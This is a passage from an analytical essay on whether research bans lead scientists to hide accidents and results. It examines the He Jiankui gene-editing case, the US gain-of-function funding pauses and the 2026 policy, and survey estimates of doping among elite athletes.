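The secret came out because He Jiankui wanted scientific credit. The same desire among researchers had made it hard to break the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA unnoticed. But it gives researchers more reason to disclose successes than failures. If both girls had been born seriously ill, He Jiankui would have had little reason to write a paper or register the trial.

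At the summit on 28 November he revealed that a second woman was pregnant. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. Xinhua's report of the verdict confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

### Why colleagues stayed silent

Ryan Ferrell, the publicist, has listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the public did. They included a Nobel laureate, business executives and people who had helped write an influential American report on gene editing. In a text message that Science obtained, He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two of his associates identified as a deputy mayor in Shenzhen's Nanshan district.

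Some of these people objected and believed this was enough. In January 2018, Matthew Porteus, a Stanford physician, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui that the experiment had no medical justification. Porteus assumed he had talked his visitor out of it, but the trial was already well under way. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, also argued against the idea and hoped staying friendly would give him some influence. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, said he had discouraged the project and then urged He Jiankui to get the proper approvals. Anyone who heard that an ethics committee had approved the trial could suppose that someone in China was supervising it.

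Others did not think it was their business. Craig Mello, the Nobel laureate, advised He Jiankui's sequencing company. When Mello learned of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this", and warned of the risk to the child's health. Yu Jun, a Chinese geneticist, was in the room for the first consent meeting. Yu told *Science* that he had been chatting about something else and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos. Bill Efcavitch, another adviser to the company, secretly hoped that the pregnancy would fail. A few had commercial ties to the project. Steve Lombardi, a consultant, had been looking for investors in a future embryo-editing business.

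Once the woman was pregnant, speaking up could no longer prevent the experiment and might have exposed her. The scientists who reviewed the manuscript for the Associated Press that November had also promised to keep it confidential.

The reporting inequality fits these bystanders better than it fits He Jiankui. Reporting him meant accusing a colleague or former student, perhaps wrongly, to a foreign authority, and nobody had said which authority to contact. For the bystanders, C, the penalty for staying silent if someone found out, was close to zero. Stanford investigated Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus and cleared all three without releasing any details. When C is zero, a bystander is better off staying silent even if discovery is certain. Banning the experiment did not change that, because the ban neither required outsiders to report nor protected them if they did. The World Health Organization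 later began to study the role of whistle-blowers in gene editing, but by the end of 2019 it had not proposed a specific way for them to report.

### The unpublished safety data

*Nature* at first thought the paper about the twins was worth sending to reviewers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019). It dropped the paper on 26 November 2018, reportedly because He Jiankui's university had said it knew nothing about the research. The team then approached bioRxiv, a website for papers that reviewers have not yet assessed. The site's editors warned that they might refuse illegal or unethical work, and the team did not pursue posting the paper there. The medical journal *JAMA* sent the paper to 11 reviewers, about three times the usual number. One of them, the Harvard geneticist George Church, said that *JAMA* rejected it in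 January 2019.

Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, saw the manuscript before the news broke. In MIT Technology Review's *We need to know what happened to CRISPR twins Lulu and Nana* (2019), he described evidence of mosaicism, meaning that different cells carried different edits, in both embryos and in Lulu's placenta. The manuscript did not mention the mosaicism. The girls may therefore have little or no protection against HIV. The team had checked only a few of the 200 to 300 cells in each embryo, so it could have missed harmful edits elsewhere. Such edits might cause cancer or heart disease, and the girls could pass them to their children.

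*MIT Technology Review* published excerpts from the manuscript in December 2019, with comments from experts, but no journal has published the full paper. Chinese authorities reportedly seized the laboratory and its data, and censors removed posts that asked what had happened to the twins. The team had planned to monitor the girls' health until they were 18. No independent scientist has published an examination of the girls, and the public knows even less about the third child.

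Much of this secrecy came after the experiment was exposed, from people who had not conducted it. The journals had a reasonable argument against publishing, which was that the prospect of prestige may lead scientists to break the rules. Musunuru replied that other scientists might repeat mistakes they had never heard of. He named Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who also wanted to create gene-edited babies. Putting the data on a public website, without a journal's endorsement, would warn people like Rebrikov and give He Jiankui little of the credit he wanted. The main difficulty is that the data describe the genes of living children, who have never agreed to their release.

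### Whether the ban caused the secrecy

The deceptions in this case look like a response to prohibition. Scientists with a valid approval don't need to forge one or keep doctors from knowing what they are putting into a patient. But the swapped blood tests got around a different rule, about HIV and fertility treatment.

Outside the hospital, He Jiankui behaved as if he had broken no serious rule. He told dozens of people, put his university's name on the registry entry and expected praise. An early item in Chinese state media, since deleted, hailed the work as a national success. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. Alta Charo, a member of that committee, asked him about those criteria on the eve of the summit, and he told her he had complied with them all. Church doubted that the Chinese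 government could have been unaware of the work, since He Jiankui "wasn't particularly secretive about it".

A vague rule with little enforcement therefore explains more of the case than prohibition does, because it allowed the experiment to go ahead. The prohibition does explain why the scientist deceived the few people who could have stopped the experiment, but lifting the ban would not have removed the need to deceive them. Porteus and Mello both thought the experiment met no real medical need, and a licensing committee that agreed with them would have rejected it. A scientist who expects to be refused a licence has the same reason to forge an approval as one who faces a ban.

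It is harder to say whether a clearer rule would have stopped He Jiankui. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, blames scientific leaders for not setting a clear enough limit. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have made any difference. In August 2017 He Jiankui was already asking Lombardi about investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, so a stricter Chinese rule might just have led him to work abroad, as Martin Cline had done in Israel and Italy.

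China tightened its criminal code in March 2021, making it an offence to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the gravest cases. This removes the doubt about punishment and probably deters hospitals as well as scientists. It also raises R, since a doctor who reported a failed pregnancy would now be confessing to a specific crime. Chinese courts can give lighter sentences to people who turn themselves in, the kind of reduction Kaplow and Shavell recommended, but nobody is known to have tested this in such a case. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui has left prison and returned to gene-editing research without government support.

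### Companies that want to edit embryos

By 2025 several American companies were planning to edit embryos. Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive, in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal's *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* called the project secretive and reported that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said the company would first do enough research to show the method was safe.

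In most US states, scientists may edit embryos for research, but they need the FDA's permission to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. For about ten years, Congress has attached a clause to its spending bills that stops the FDA from considering any trial that involves gene-edited embryos, which makes such trials illegal. The clause also stops the FDA from assessing a company's safety data as part of a trial application, however good the data are.

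Companies have therefore looked at other countries. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Katherine Long in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. A founder of another company, Bootstrap Bio, has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, which he thought would take one to two years with enough money. Attendees had to agree not to reveal who else was there, although the organisers later released videos of some of the talks.

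John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used DNA from a second woman's egg to help a patient have a child in 2016. He did the work in Mexico because American rules did not allow it. In 2018 Zhang and He Jiankui discussed opening a clinic together in China. The journal Science reported that they took the idea to officials on Hainan, an island that wanted to attract medical tourists.

Cathy Tie, a biotechnology entrepreneur, chose to work in the United States. When she announced her company, she told NPR (2025) that it would work "in the light, with transparency". The company, later called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that in September it was testing its technology on cells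 in New York. An American company that obeys the current rules can work openly up to the point of pregnancy, so the law gives it little reason to hide a failed laboratory experiment.

In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy specialists called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, citing unsolved safety problems and the lack of a compelling medical need. One analysis estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would be almost certain to pass a serious single-gene disease to every embryo. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the organisations also asked governments to strengthen their legal bans and proposed restricting access to the necessary equipment and materials. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses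 several of the main editing tools, already forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in people.

The organisations repeated their call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). They asked journals, funders and regulators to deny recognition to anyone working outside the rules, and governments to prevent medical tourism. Smith and Hunt, two leaders of the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, made the case again the following August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026). Denying recognition would reduce the rewards for anyone who follows He Jiankui's example, but it could also keep their safety findings hidden unless someone else collects and releases the data.

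No country is known to have adopted the ten-year moratorium as law, and nobody has publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo. If a company started a pregnancy in the Emirates or Honduras, its accidents would be unusually hard to detect. Doctors cannot check every cell of an embryo without destroying it, and an illness caused by an unintended edit might appear only years later, after the family had gone home to a doctor who didn't know about the editing.

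## Pauses and bans on gain-of-function research

Since 2014 the United States government has twice cut off funding for some gain-of-function research, but it has not made such research a crime in itself. A scientist who reports an accident therefore risks losing a grant, rather than the prison sentence possible under China's embryo-editing law. The newest version of the funding ban, from July 2026, makes the financial risk much larger and covers unexpected results as well as planned experiments.

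### The accidents of 2014 and the first funding pause

The dispute began in 2011 with two NIH-funded studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could start spreading through the air between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

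The government acted only after accidents in its own laboratories in the summer of 2014. In June a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta gave colleagues samples of anthrax bacteria that its staff wrongly believed were dead. Dozens of employees took antibiotics as a precaution, and none fell ill. On 1 July a scientist found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland. CDC then disclosed that its influenza laboratory had sent the Department of Agriculture a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that on 11 July CDC announced it had stopped shipping high-hazard materials. Days later Congress's auditors found that no federal body was responsible for overseeing high-containment laboratories as a whole.

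The influenza laboratory learned of the contamination in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it for about six weeks. No pause was in force at the time, so fear of violating one can't explain the delay.

That October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists with other funders to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still study natural strains, and an agency head could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. NIH later let about half of the affected projects continue.

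The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, began reviewing such projects before funding them. No other department set up a review of this kind. The health department did not publish its assessments or say how many projects researchers had withdrawn after referral, arguing that confidentiality allowed candid criticism.

Researchers could have concluded from this that admitting accidents leads to shutdowns. None of the three accidents happened in a gain-of-function experiment, yet within months of the government disclosing them, university scientists who had nothing to do with them lost funding. The reporting inequality includes only what the person reporting stands to lose, but here much of the loss fell on other people. A scientist who cares about the field might keep quiet to protect colleagues, much as Rutter and Goodman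 had reason to in 1977. There is no direct evidence that anyone reasoned this way after 2014. The disclosures also showed the public a problem and made the government respond. But if the response is usually to stop the research, the people who have to report the next accident have a reason not to, because they would lose their work.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, which would have required extra review for pathogens made more transmissible, more virulent or better able to escape immunity. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the policy within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). The replacement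 came almost eleven months after that deadline.

Meanwhile, in June 2025, NIH gave scientists 13 days to report any of their own activities that met the new definition, including unfunded collaborations, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. Unlike in 2014, NIH accepted no requests for exceptions.

Staff at the infectious disease institute listed projects that might qualify, then removed those they judged harmless. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH called the removals inappropriate and said its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered staff to submit the full list. NIH paused 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to a *Science* news story translated in Huxiu's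 *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some of the others studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

The pause was meant to be temporary, but the projects were still on hold more than a year later. Anyone deciding whether to flag a borderline experiment now knows that flagging it may stop the work for more than a year, even if a reviewer eventually finds it harmless.

### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

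In late April 2025 the federal health department halted all research at an NIH laboratory over a safety incident. The laboratory, the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, studies Ebola and other deadly viruses. An unnamed department official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The official also said that the director, whom the department had placed on leave, had not immediately reported the incident to superiors.

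The incident happened on 10 March 2025, seven weeks before the shutdown, according to a letter that three members of Congress sent in March 2026 (Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026)). The facility had 168 staff. A year later, the lawmakers were still asking when the shutdown had officially ended, what the FBI had found and what had happened to the employees on leave.

Staff at other laboratories could conclude from this that they should report quickly, since the director apparently lost her position, at least for a time, over an alleged delay. But they could also conclude that a report may halt the work of everyone in the building. The department blamed a poor safety culture and repeated incidents, which would be a good reason to close a laboratory that handles Ebola. But it has published little that would let outsiders judge whether a prompt report would have led to a milder response.

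### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research on any biological agent if the work seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules used lists of pathogens, but this one covers all pathogens. Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research, and it can receive federal money once a new independent board has reviewed it and any changes needed to avoid those outcomes are in place.

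**Signed attestations.** The scientist leading a project must state in writing whether it meets either definition. The institution must attest that the scientist is right, and a designated official must certify the whole application "under penalty of law". Every grant must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The law firm Butler Snow reads this as exposing institutions to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly lies to get federal money. A colleague who exposes the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and the employer may not retaliate. Attestations therefore raise q, the chance of discovery, by giving everyone in the laboratory a financial reason to report a deliberate lie.

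Under the Act, a court may also reduce triple damages to double for a violator who tells the government everything within 30 days and cooperates fully. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, this reduction is far too small. If the chance of discovery is one in four, an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay three-quarters of the government's loss, while one who confesses pays twice the loss.

If research under way "may meet" the definition of dangerous research, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty covers what the scientists have made. Accidents fall under other rules, such as NIH's requirement that laboratories immediately report exposures to dangerous pathogens. But an honest accident report can reveal that a scientist missed the 24-hour deadline. Suppose a technician pricks herself with a virus, and the lead scientist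 had noticed a week earlier that it had become unusually transmissible but did not report it. The lead scientist might report the needlestick but leave out what was unusual about the virus, which the technician's doctors need to know.

The penalty for "failure to recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had anticipated can include losing current federal grants and being ineligible for new ones in the life sciences for up to five years. The wording covers a scientist who misunderstood a result as well as one who hid it. A scientist who realises in March that a January experiment was dangerous can report it only by admitting to having missed the danger for two months. The longer the scientist waits, the more there is to admit, as was the case for Soviet officials after Sverdlovsk.

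**Institutional liability.** The government may treat a scientist's violation as the university's own, with the same penalties. This gives universities a strong reason to train staff and watch for problems, and a large university can afford to do both. But the safety officer who takes a worried researcher's call works for a university that could lose all its federal life sciences funding. By contrast, Stanford had little to lose by asking what its faculty knew about He Jiankui.

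Each year, the review board may audit up to 25% of negative attestations, in which scientists declare that their projects are not dangerous research, but it could also audit none. An audit of a grant application might catch a misleading description of the planned work, but it would probably miss an unexpected result recorded only in a notebook.

**Private research.** An institution that takes federal life sciences money must tell its main funding agency each year about any dangerous or potentially dangerous research it does with other money. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, although not doing so could count against them if they later apply for funds. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service (2023) quotes a 2023 estimate that about a quarter of American research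 on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Private laboratories must register if they hold certain listed germs and toxins, such as Ebola virus. But the Congressional Research Service also reports that auditors have been asking since 2009 for a single federal body to assess the risk from unsupervised private research, and that they repeated the request in 2023.

### What an honest reporter can expect

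Under the policy, a scientist who stops work and notifies the agency within 24 hours has obeyed the rule, and so should escape the penalty for failing to report. The work may resume with changes if it turns out to be only potentially dangerous, but federal funding for it must end if it meets the full definition. The policy has no provision for leniency in return for reporting, and no protection for a scientist who reports late or an institution that discovers a violation and comes forward.

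In a hypothetical example, a laboratory depends on $1 million a year in federal grants, and one of its projects, worth $400,000 a year, produces a result that may be banned. Reporting the result would halt the project for two years, so R is $0.8 million. If the laboratory hid the result and someone found out, it would lose all its grants for five years, so C is $5 million.

| Case | R ($ million) | C ($ million) | q | q × C ($ million) | Cheaper choice |
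|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report, a quarter of hidden results found | 0.8 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Report |
| Prompt report, an eighth found | 0.8 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.63 | Hide |
| Late report that brings the full penalty | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | Hide |

A laboratory that can still report promptly is better off telling the agency if the chance of discovery is above 16%. In a university the chance is probably higher than that, because students and rivals talk and an attractive result is hard to keep out of a paper. A severe penalty for hiding therefore encourages prompt reporting. But a late report brings the same full penalty as being discovered, so a laboratory that has missed the deadline is better off hiding unless discovery is certain. The policy is therefore hardest on people who made an honest mistake and only later understood it, like the researchers in San Francisco who had used an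 uncertified plasmid.

Agencies could remove much of the incentive to hide mistakes without a new law. Under the policy, violations "may" lead to revocation and ineligibility, so an agency could announce that it will not impose either penalty on a scientist who reports an honest mistake as soon as she recognises it. Aviation's "just culture" and Canada's laboratory licences offer models for separating honest error from misconduct.

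The agencies' guidance for institutions was due within 120 days. That deadline passed in November 2026, and no agency is known to have published any guidance by early December. The policy gives agencies until January 2027 to write the new terms into their grants. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the projects flagged in 2025 will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are ready.

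NIH has, however, proposed new rules on accidents. Institutions currently must report significant accidents in recombinant DNA research to NIH within 30 days, or immediately in the more serious cases, and outsiders can obtain the reports under freedom of information law. The draft rules in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover nearly all biomedical laboratory research with biohazards, including privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. Institutions would no longer report less serious incidents to NIH, such as most animal bites in lower-risk laboratories. But they would have to post every incident report on a public website, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026).

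Posting the reports publicly would let laboratories learn from each other's accidents and neighbours see what happens nearby. It would also make a university that reports forty minor spills look worse than one that reports none, even if the second has stopped asking staff to report them. NIH's table lists no new protection for the people who file the reports. The comment period closed in October 2026, and the rules are not yet final.

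### What is known about laboratory accidents

For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) collected every account they could find in journals, news reports and public databases. They counted 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. Staff errors in following procedures caused about 69% of the infections. Most of the germs were fairly ordinary. One type of salmonella caused half of the infections, including 109 in a single outbreak among students and staff at American teaching and clinical laboratories.

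The count is certainly too low, and Blacksell and colleagues warn that relying on public information biased it. The United States had 238 of the infections and China 11. This difference probably has more to do with who publishes than with safety, since American laboratories are unlikely to be twenty times as dangerous. In 1951, two American researchers surveyed about 5,000 American laboratories directly and learned of 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. That is more than four times as many infections as Blacksell and colleagues found in two decades of publications worldwide. Laboratories were less safe in 1951, and some of those infections dated back years, but the gap suggests that published accounts can miss many cases.

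Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, which discusses the same review. Even in rich countries, a laboratory may record an accident in its own ledger and never pass it on, according to Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches*. Accidents therefore go unreported even without a ban, often because nobody has told the laboratory whom to inform rather than because it is hiding them.

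The United States collects more accident reports than most countries, but no single register combines them. The germ involved and the funder of the research determine which agency receives a report, and some accidents are never reported outside the institution. In 2016 GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, found that senior officials at four of the eight departments with high-containment laboratories did not routinely receive incident reports, typically because no rule required it. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) compared American guidance with that of ten other members of the G20 group of large economies. Australia, Canada and China had written guidance that included most of the American precautions for high-risk germs, but GAO did not examine whether anyone followed these precautions.

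No known published count compares accidents before and after either American funding ban. Even a perfect register of accidents might not settle the question, because the 2014 pause affected only about 20 projects. If each had a 2% chance of an accident per year, as in the earlier example, there would be about one accident every two and a half years on average. The three years of the pause could easily have passed without one, whether or not anyone was hiding accidents. So there is no statistical evidence on whether these bans led American scientists to conceal accidents.

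### EcoHealth and the Wuhan grant

The Congressional Research Service warns that a funding ban could push gain-of-function research to less restrictive countries or to private companies. The American funding pause did not send coronavirus research to Wuhan, although people often cite a grant for work there as an example. NIH awarded that grant in 2014, several months before the pause, to EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation in New York. EcoHealth wanted to study bats that live in China, and it passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

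The grant better illustrates how hard it is for a funder to learn what happens in a laboratory abroad. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered some of the Wuhan experiments, which tested whether altered bat viruses could infect human cells, and decided that it did not. Some critics still think the pause should have covered them. Others argue that the experiments did not make the virus more transmissible, because the original could already infect human cells. NIH did require EcoHealth to stop and tell it immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the original.

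In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, wrote to Congress that mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this right away, even though the grant required it to. He added that the viruses in the study were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. EcoHealth replied that it had included the data in its April 2018 annual report and that nobody at NIH had objected.

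The two sides also disagreed about the following year's report, which was due in September 2019 but reached NIH in August 2021. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file on time. NIH said it could find no evidence of that. In January 2023, the health department's inspector general concluded that the report was almost two years late and that NIH had failed to follow up when it did not arrive. NIH asked for the Wuhan laboratory's notebooks, but EcoHealth did not have them and the laboratory did not hand them over. In January 2025, the department barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years.

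The origin of COVID-19 is disputed. The Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory or research accident was the likely source, while the Democratic minority considered both an accident and a natural origin plausible.

No accident is known to have happened in the experiments that NIH and EcoHealth argued about. Their dispute was over a result that might have required the researchers to stop, and the 24-hour rule of 2026 also covers results of this kind. In both cases, the researchers must decide whether a result is alarming enough to report. By EcoHealth's account, the system failed because nobody at NIH noticed the data that the researchers had disclosed in their report. By NIH's account, it failed because EcoHealth did not report the result separately and immediately. A tougher penalty might lead researchers to report such results promptly, but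 it would not help NIH notice results that they had already disclosed.

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", which include China, according to the *Science* story. Before funding research in other countries, agencies must check that the foreign institution meets American safety standards. American taxpayers will therefore no longer pay for experiments in Wuhan, but China can still pay for them, and NIH will have no right to any reports. NIH was getting little information under the grant, so the loss may be small. The loss would matter more in a country whose laboratories had been cooperating.

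### The arguments for and against the ban

Supporters of the ban argue that a virus altered to spread easily could kill people worldwide who never agreed to the risk and gained nothing from the research. A small reduction in the chance of such a virus escaping may therefore be worth more than everything the experiments teach. Supporters also doubt that the experiments teach much. They argue that gain-of-function work has not led to vaccines or drugs, and that safer methods, such as computer modelling or research on vaccines that work against many strains, could do as much good. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in a newspaper article that agencies should not judge the safety of projects they want to fund, which is why the new board is independent of them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he called the policy the first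 explicit prohibition on research that could "significantly endanger American lives".

This argument holds even if a ban leads some researchers to hide accidents. Most American academic virologists depend on federal grants, and few could run a high-containment laboratory in secret. If the ban stops nearly all the most dangerous experiments, the few researchers who continue would have to be extraordinarily careless to cancel out the benefit.

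The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy covers far more than the most dangerous experiments. In a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it warned that closing such broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wants the government to spend on safer facilities and better training instead. Viruses change on their own, and defenders of the research argue that only such experiments can prove that a natural virus could cause a pandemic. This evidence can help officials decide which vaccines to prepare. If a natural pandemic is much more likely than a laboratory one, a ban that weakens preparation could cause more deaths than it prevents.

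Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they run it. She thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The tuberculosis projects support her complaint that the policy is too broad, but not her view of its motive. Scientists who fear the rules will more often drop a project than hide it, and an abandoned project has no accidents. But others will continue work they believe is allowed, and some of them will be wrong. The government most needs reports from these scientists, who are also the most likely to stay quiet because of the penalty for failing to recognise a result.

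Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, has long argued for stricter controls on this research, but he also has doubts about the policy. He said its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how agencies carry it out. If they interpret it narrowly, dangerous work would continue, since a scientist could describe almost any experiment as unlikely to cause serious harm. A broad interpretation would pause more projects like the tuberculosis studies, and laboratories would learn to say as little as possible about surprising results.

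## Doping in sport

Doping means using drugs or methods that sports authorities prohibit, such as anabolic steroids, which are synthetic relatives of testosterone that build muscle. Researchers have tried to count the athletes who secretly dope, whereas nobody has a good count of the accidents that American virologists may have hidden. This is the only case here with an estimate of hidden activity.

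Doping in sport is a less direct guide to research bans, because anti-doping rules apply mainly to the athletes who use the drugs. But the rules also affect who can study the drugs and who learns about their harms. A doctor who supervises an athlete's doping also risks a ban from sport, and clinical trials seldom test doses as high as athletes take. The equivalent of a laboratory accident is an injury from the drugs, such as heart or liver damage, and an athlete who reports one may have to confess to doping.

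### How many athletes dope

The usual ban for deliberate steroid use is four years, so few athletes will admit to it in an ordinary questionnaire, even an anonymous one. A technique called randomised response protects them because the researcher cannot tell which question an athlete answered.

*Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) gives the wording that researchers used to ask athletes about doping at two competitions in 2011. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only the yes or no, not which question the athlete had answered.

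Suppose that 900 athletes take part. About 300 get the birthday question, and about 150 of them say yes. The other 600 get the doping question. If 390 athletes say yes in total, about 240 of them must be admitting to doping, which is 40% of the 600. Nobody can tell which 240, but the estimate is less precise because a third of the athletes reveal nothing about doping. The method also can't stop athletes from lying or misreading the instructions.

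*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) summarises a study of elite German athletes in which only 0.2% admitted doping when asked directly, against 6.8% when asked by an indirect method that gave them more protection. But about 7% admitted using illegal drugs under either method. The athletes seem to have feared the rules of sport more than the criminal law, perhaps because a doping ban could end their careers.

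The best-known survey is Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*. It covered 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. The researchers estimated that 43.6% of athletes in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha had doped in the past year. After allowing for various ways athletes might have answered wrongly, they put the figures at no less than 30% and 45%. Official tests at the same events were positive for 0.5% and 3.6%, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a 2026 review.

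Petróczi and colleagues later published much lower estimates from the same two events. These estimates come from a second survey that used a different method, though people sometimes describe them as a reanalysis of the original answers. In the second survey, athletes read five statements, four about a birthday and one about doping, and reported only how many were true.

| Competition | First method (95% interval) | Second method (95% interval) | Positive tests |
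|---|---|---|---|
| Daegu | 43.6% (39.4–47.9) | 21.2% (9.7–32.7) | 0.5% |
| Doha | 57.1% (52.4–61.8) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4) | 3.6% |

Ulrich and colleagues replied that the second method also gave a figure of 8.6% for dietary supplement use in Doha, when other research suggests that about 70% of elite athletes take supplements. They suspected that athletes had made mistakes adding up the true statements in their heads. A model that allowed for such mistakes gave doping rates of 37% in Daegu and 40% in Doha from the same answers. It fitted the Doha answers better than the model of Petróczi and colleagues did, but it fitted the Daegu answers worse. The reply therefore shows that the second survey can't settle how common doping was, but it doesn't show that the first survey was right.

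Petróczi and colleagues pointed out that most other indirect surveys of elite sport put doping prevalence between 0 and 25%. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Petróczi, pooled 34 studies in *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models*. They estimated that 22.6% of competitive athletes had ever doped in surveys covering several sports, and 12.7% in surveys of a single sport. Ulrich and colleagues think the figures from Daegu and Doha are higher because most of the other surveys covered regional or national events, where athletes have less to gain.

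Even the lower estimates are about 40 times the rate of positive tests in Daegu and three times the rate in Doha. These ratios don't measure an athlete's chance of escaping detection over a career, because the survey covered a whole year, while a test at a championship can miss a drug that an athlete stopped taking weeks earlier. But they show that a ban with regular testing can leave most of the banned activity hidden.

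An embargo on the 2011 results lasted until 2016, although the *New York Times* reported some of the findings in 2013 and a British parliamentary committee published a confidential manuscript in 2015. The authors had not consented to the committee's disclosure, according to the University of Tübingen's *Doping study many doping cases remain undiscovered in professional sport*. The world athletics federation approved the paper for submission in late 2016. A sports federation has reason to be wary of such findings because they suggest that its testing doesn't work.

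### East Germany's secret experiments

A survey of this kind can't show what the drugs did to the athletes. Doctors in East Germany recorded those effects but kept the records secret. After the Communist government fell, the cell biologist Werner Franke and his wife, the former Olympic discus thrower Brigitte Berendonk, obtained many of the documents. *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* (Franke and Berendonk, 1997) describes a programme in which hundreds of doctors and scientists gave steroids to several thousand athletes every year, including children.

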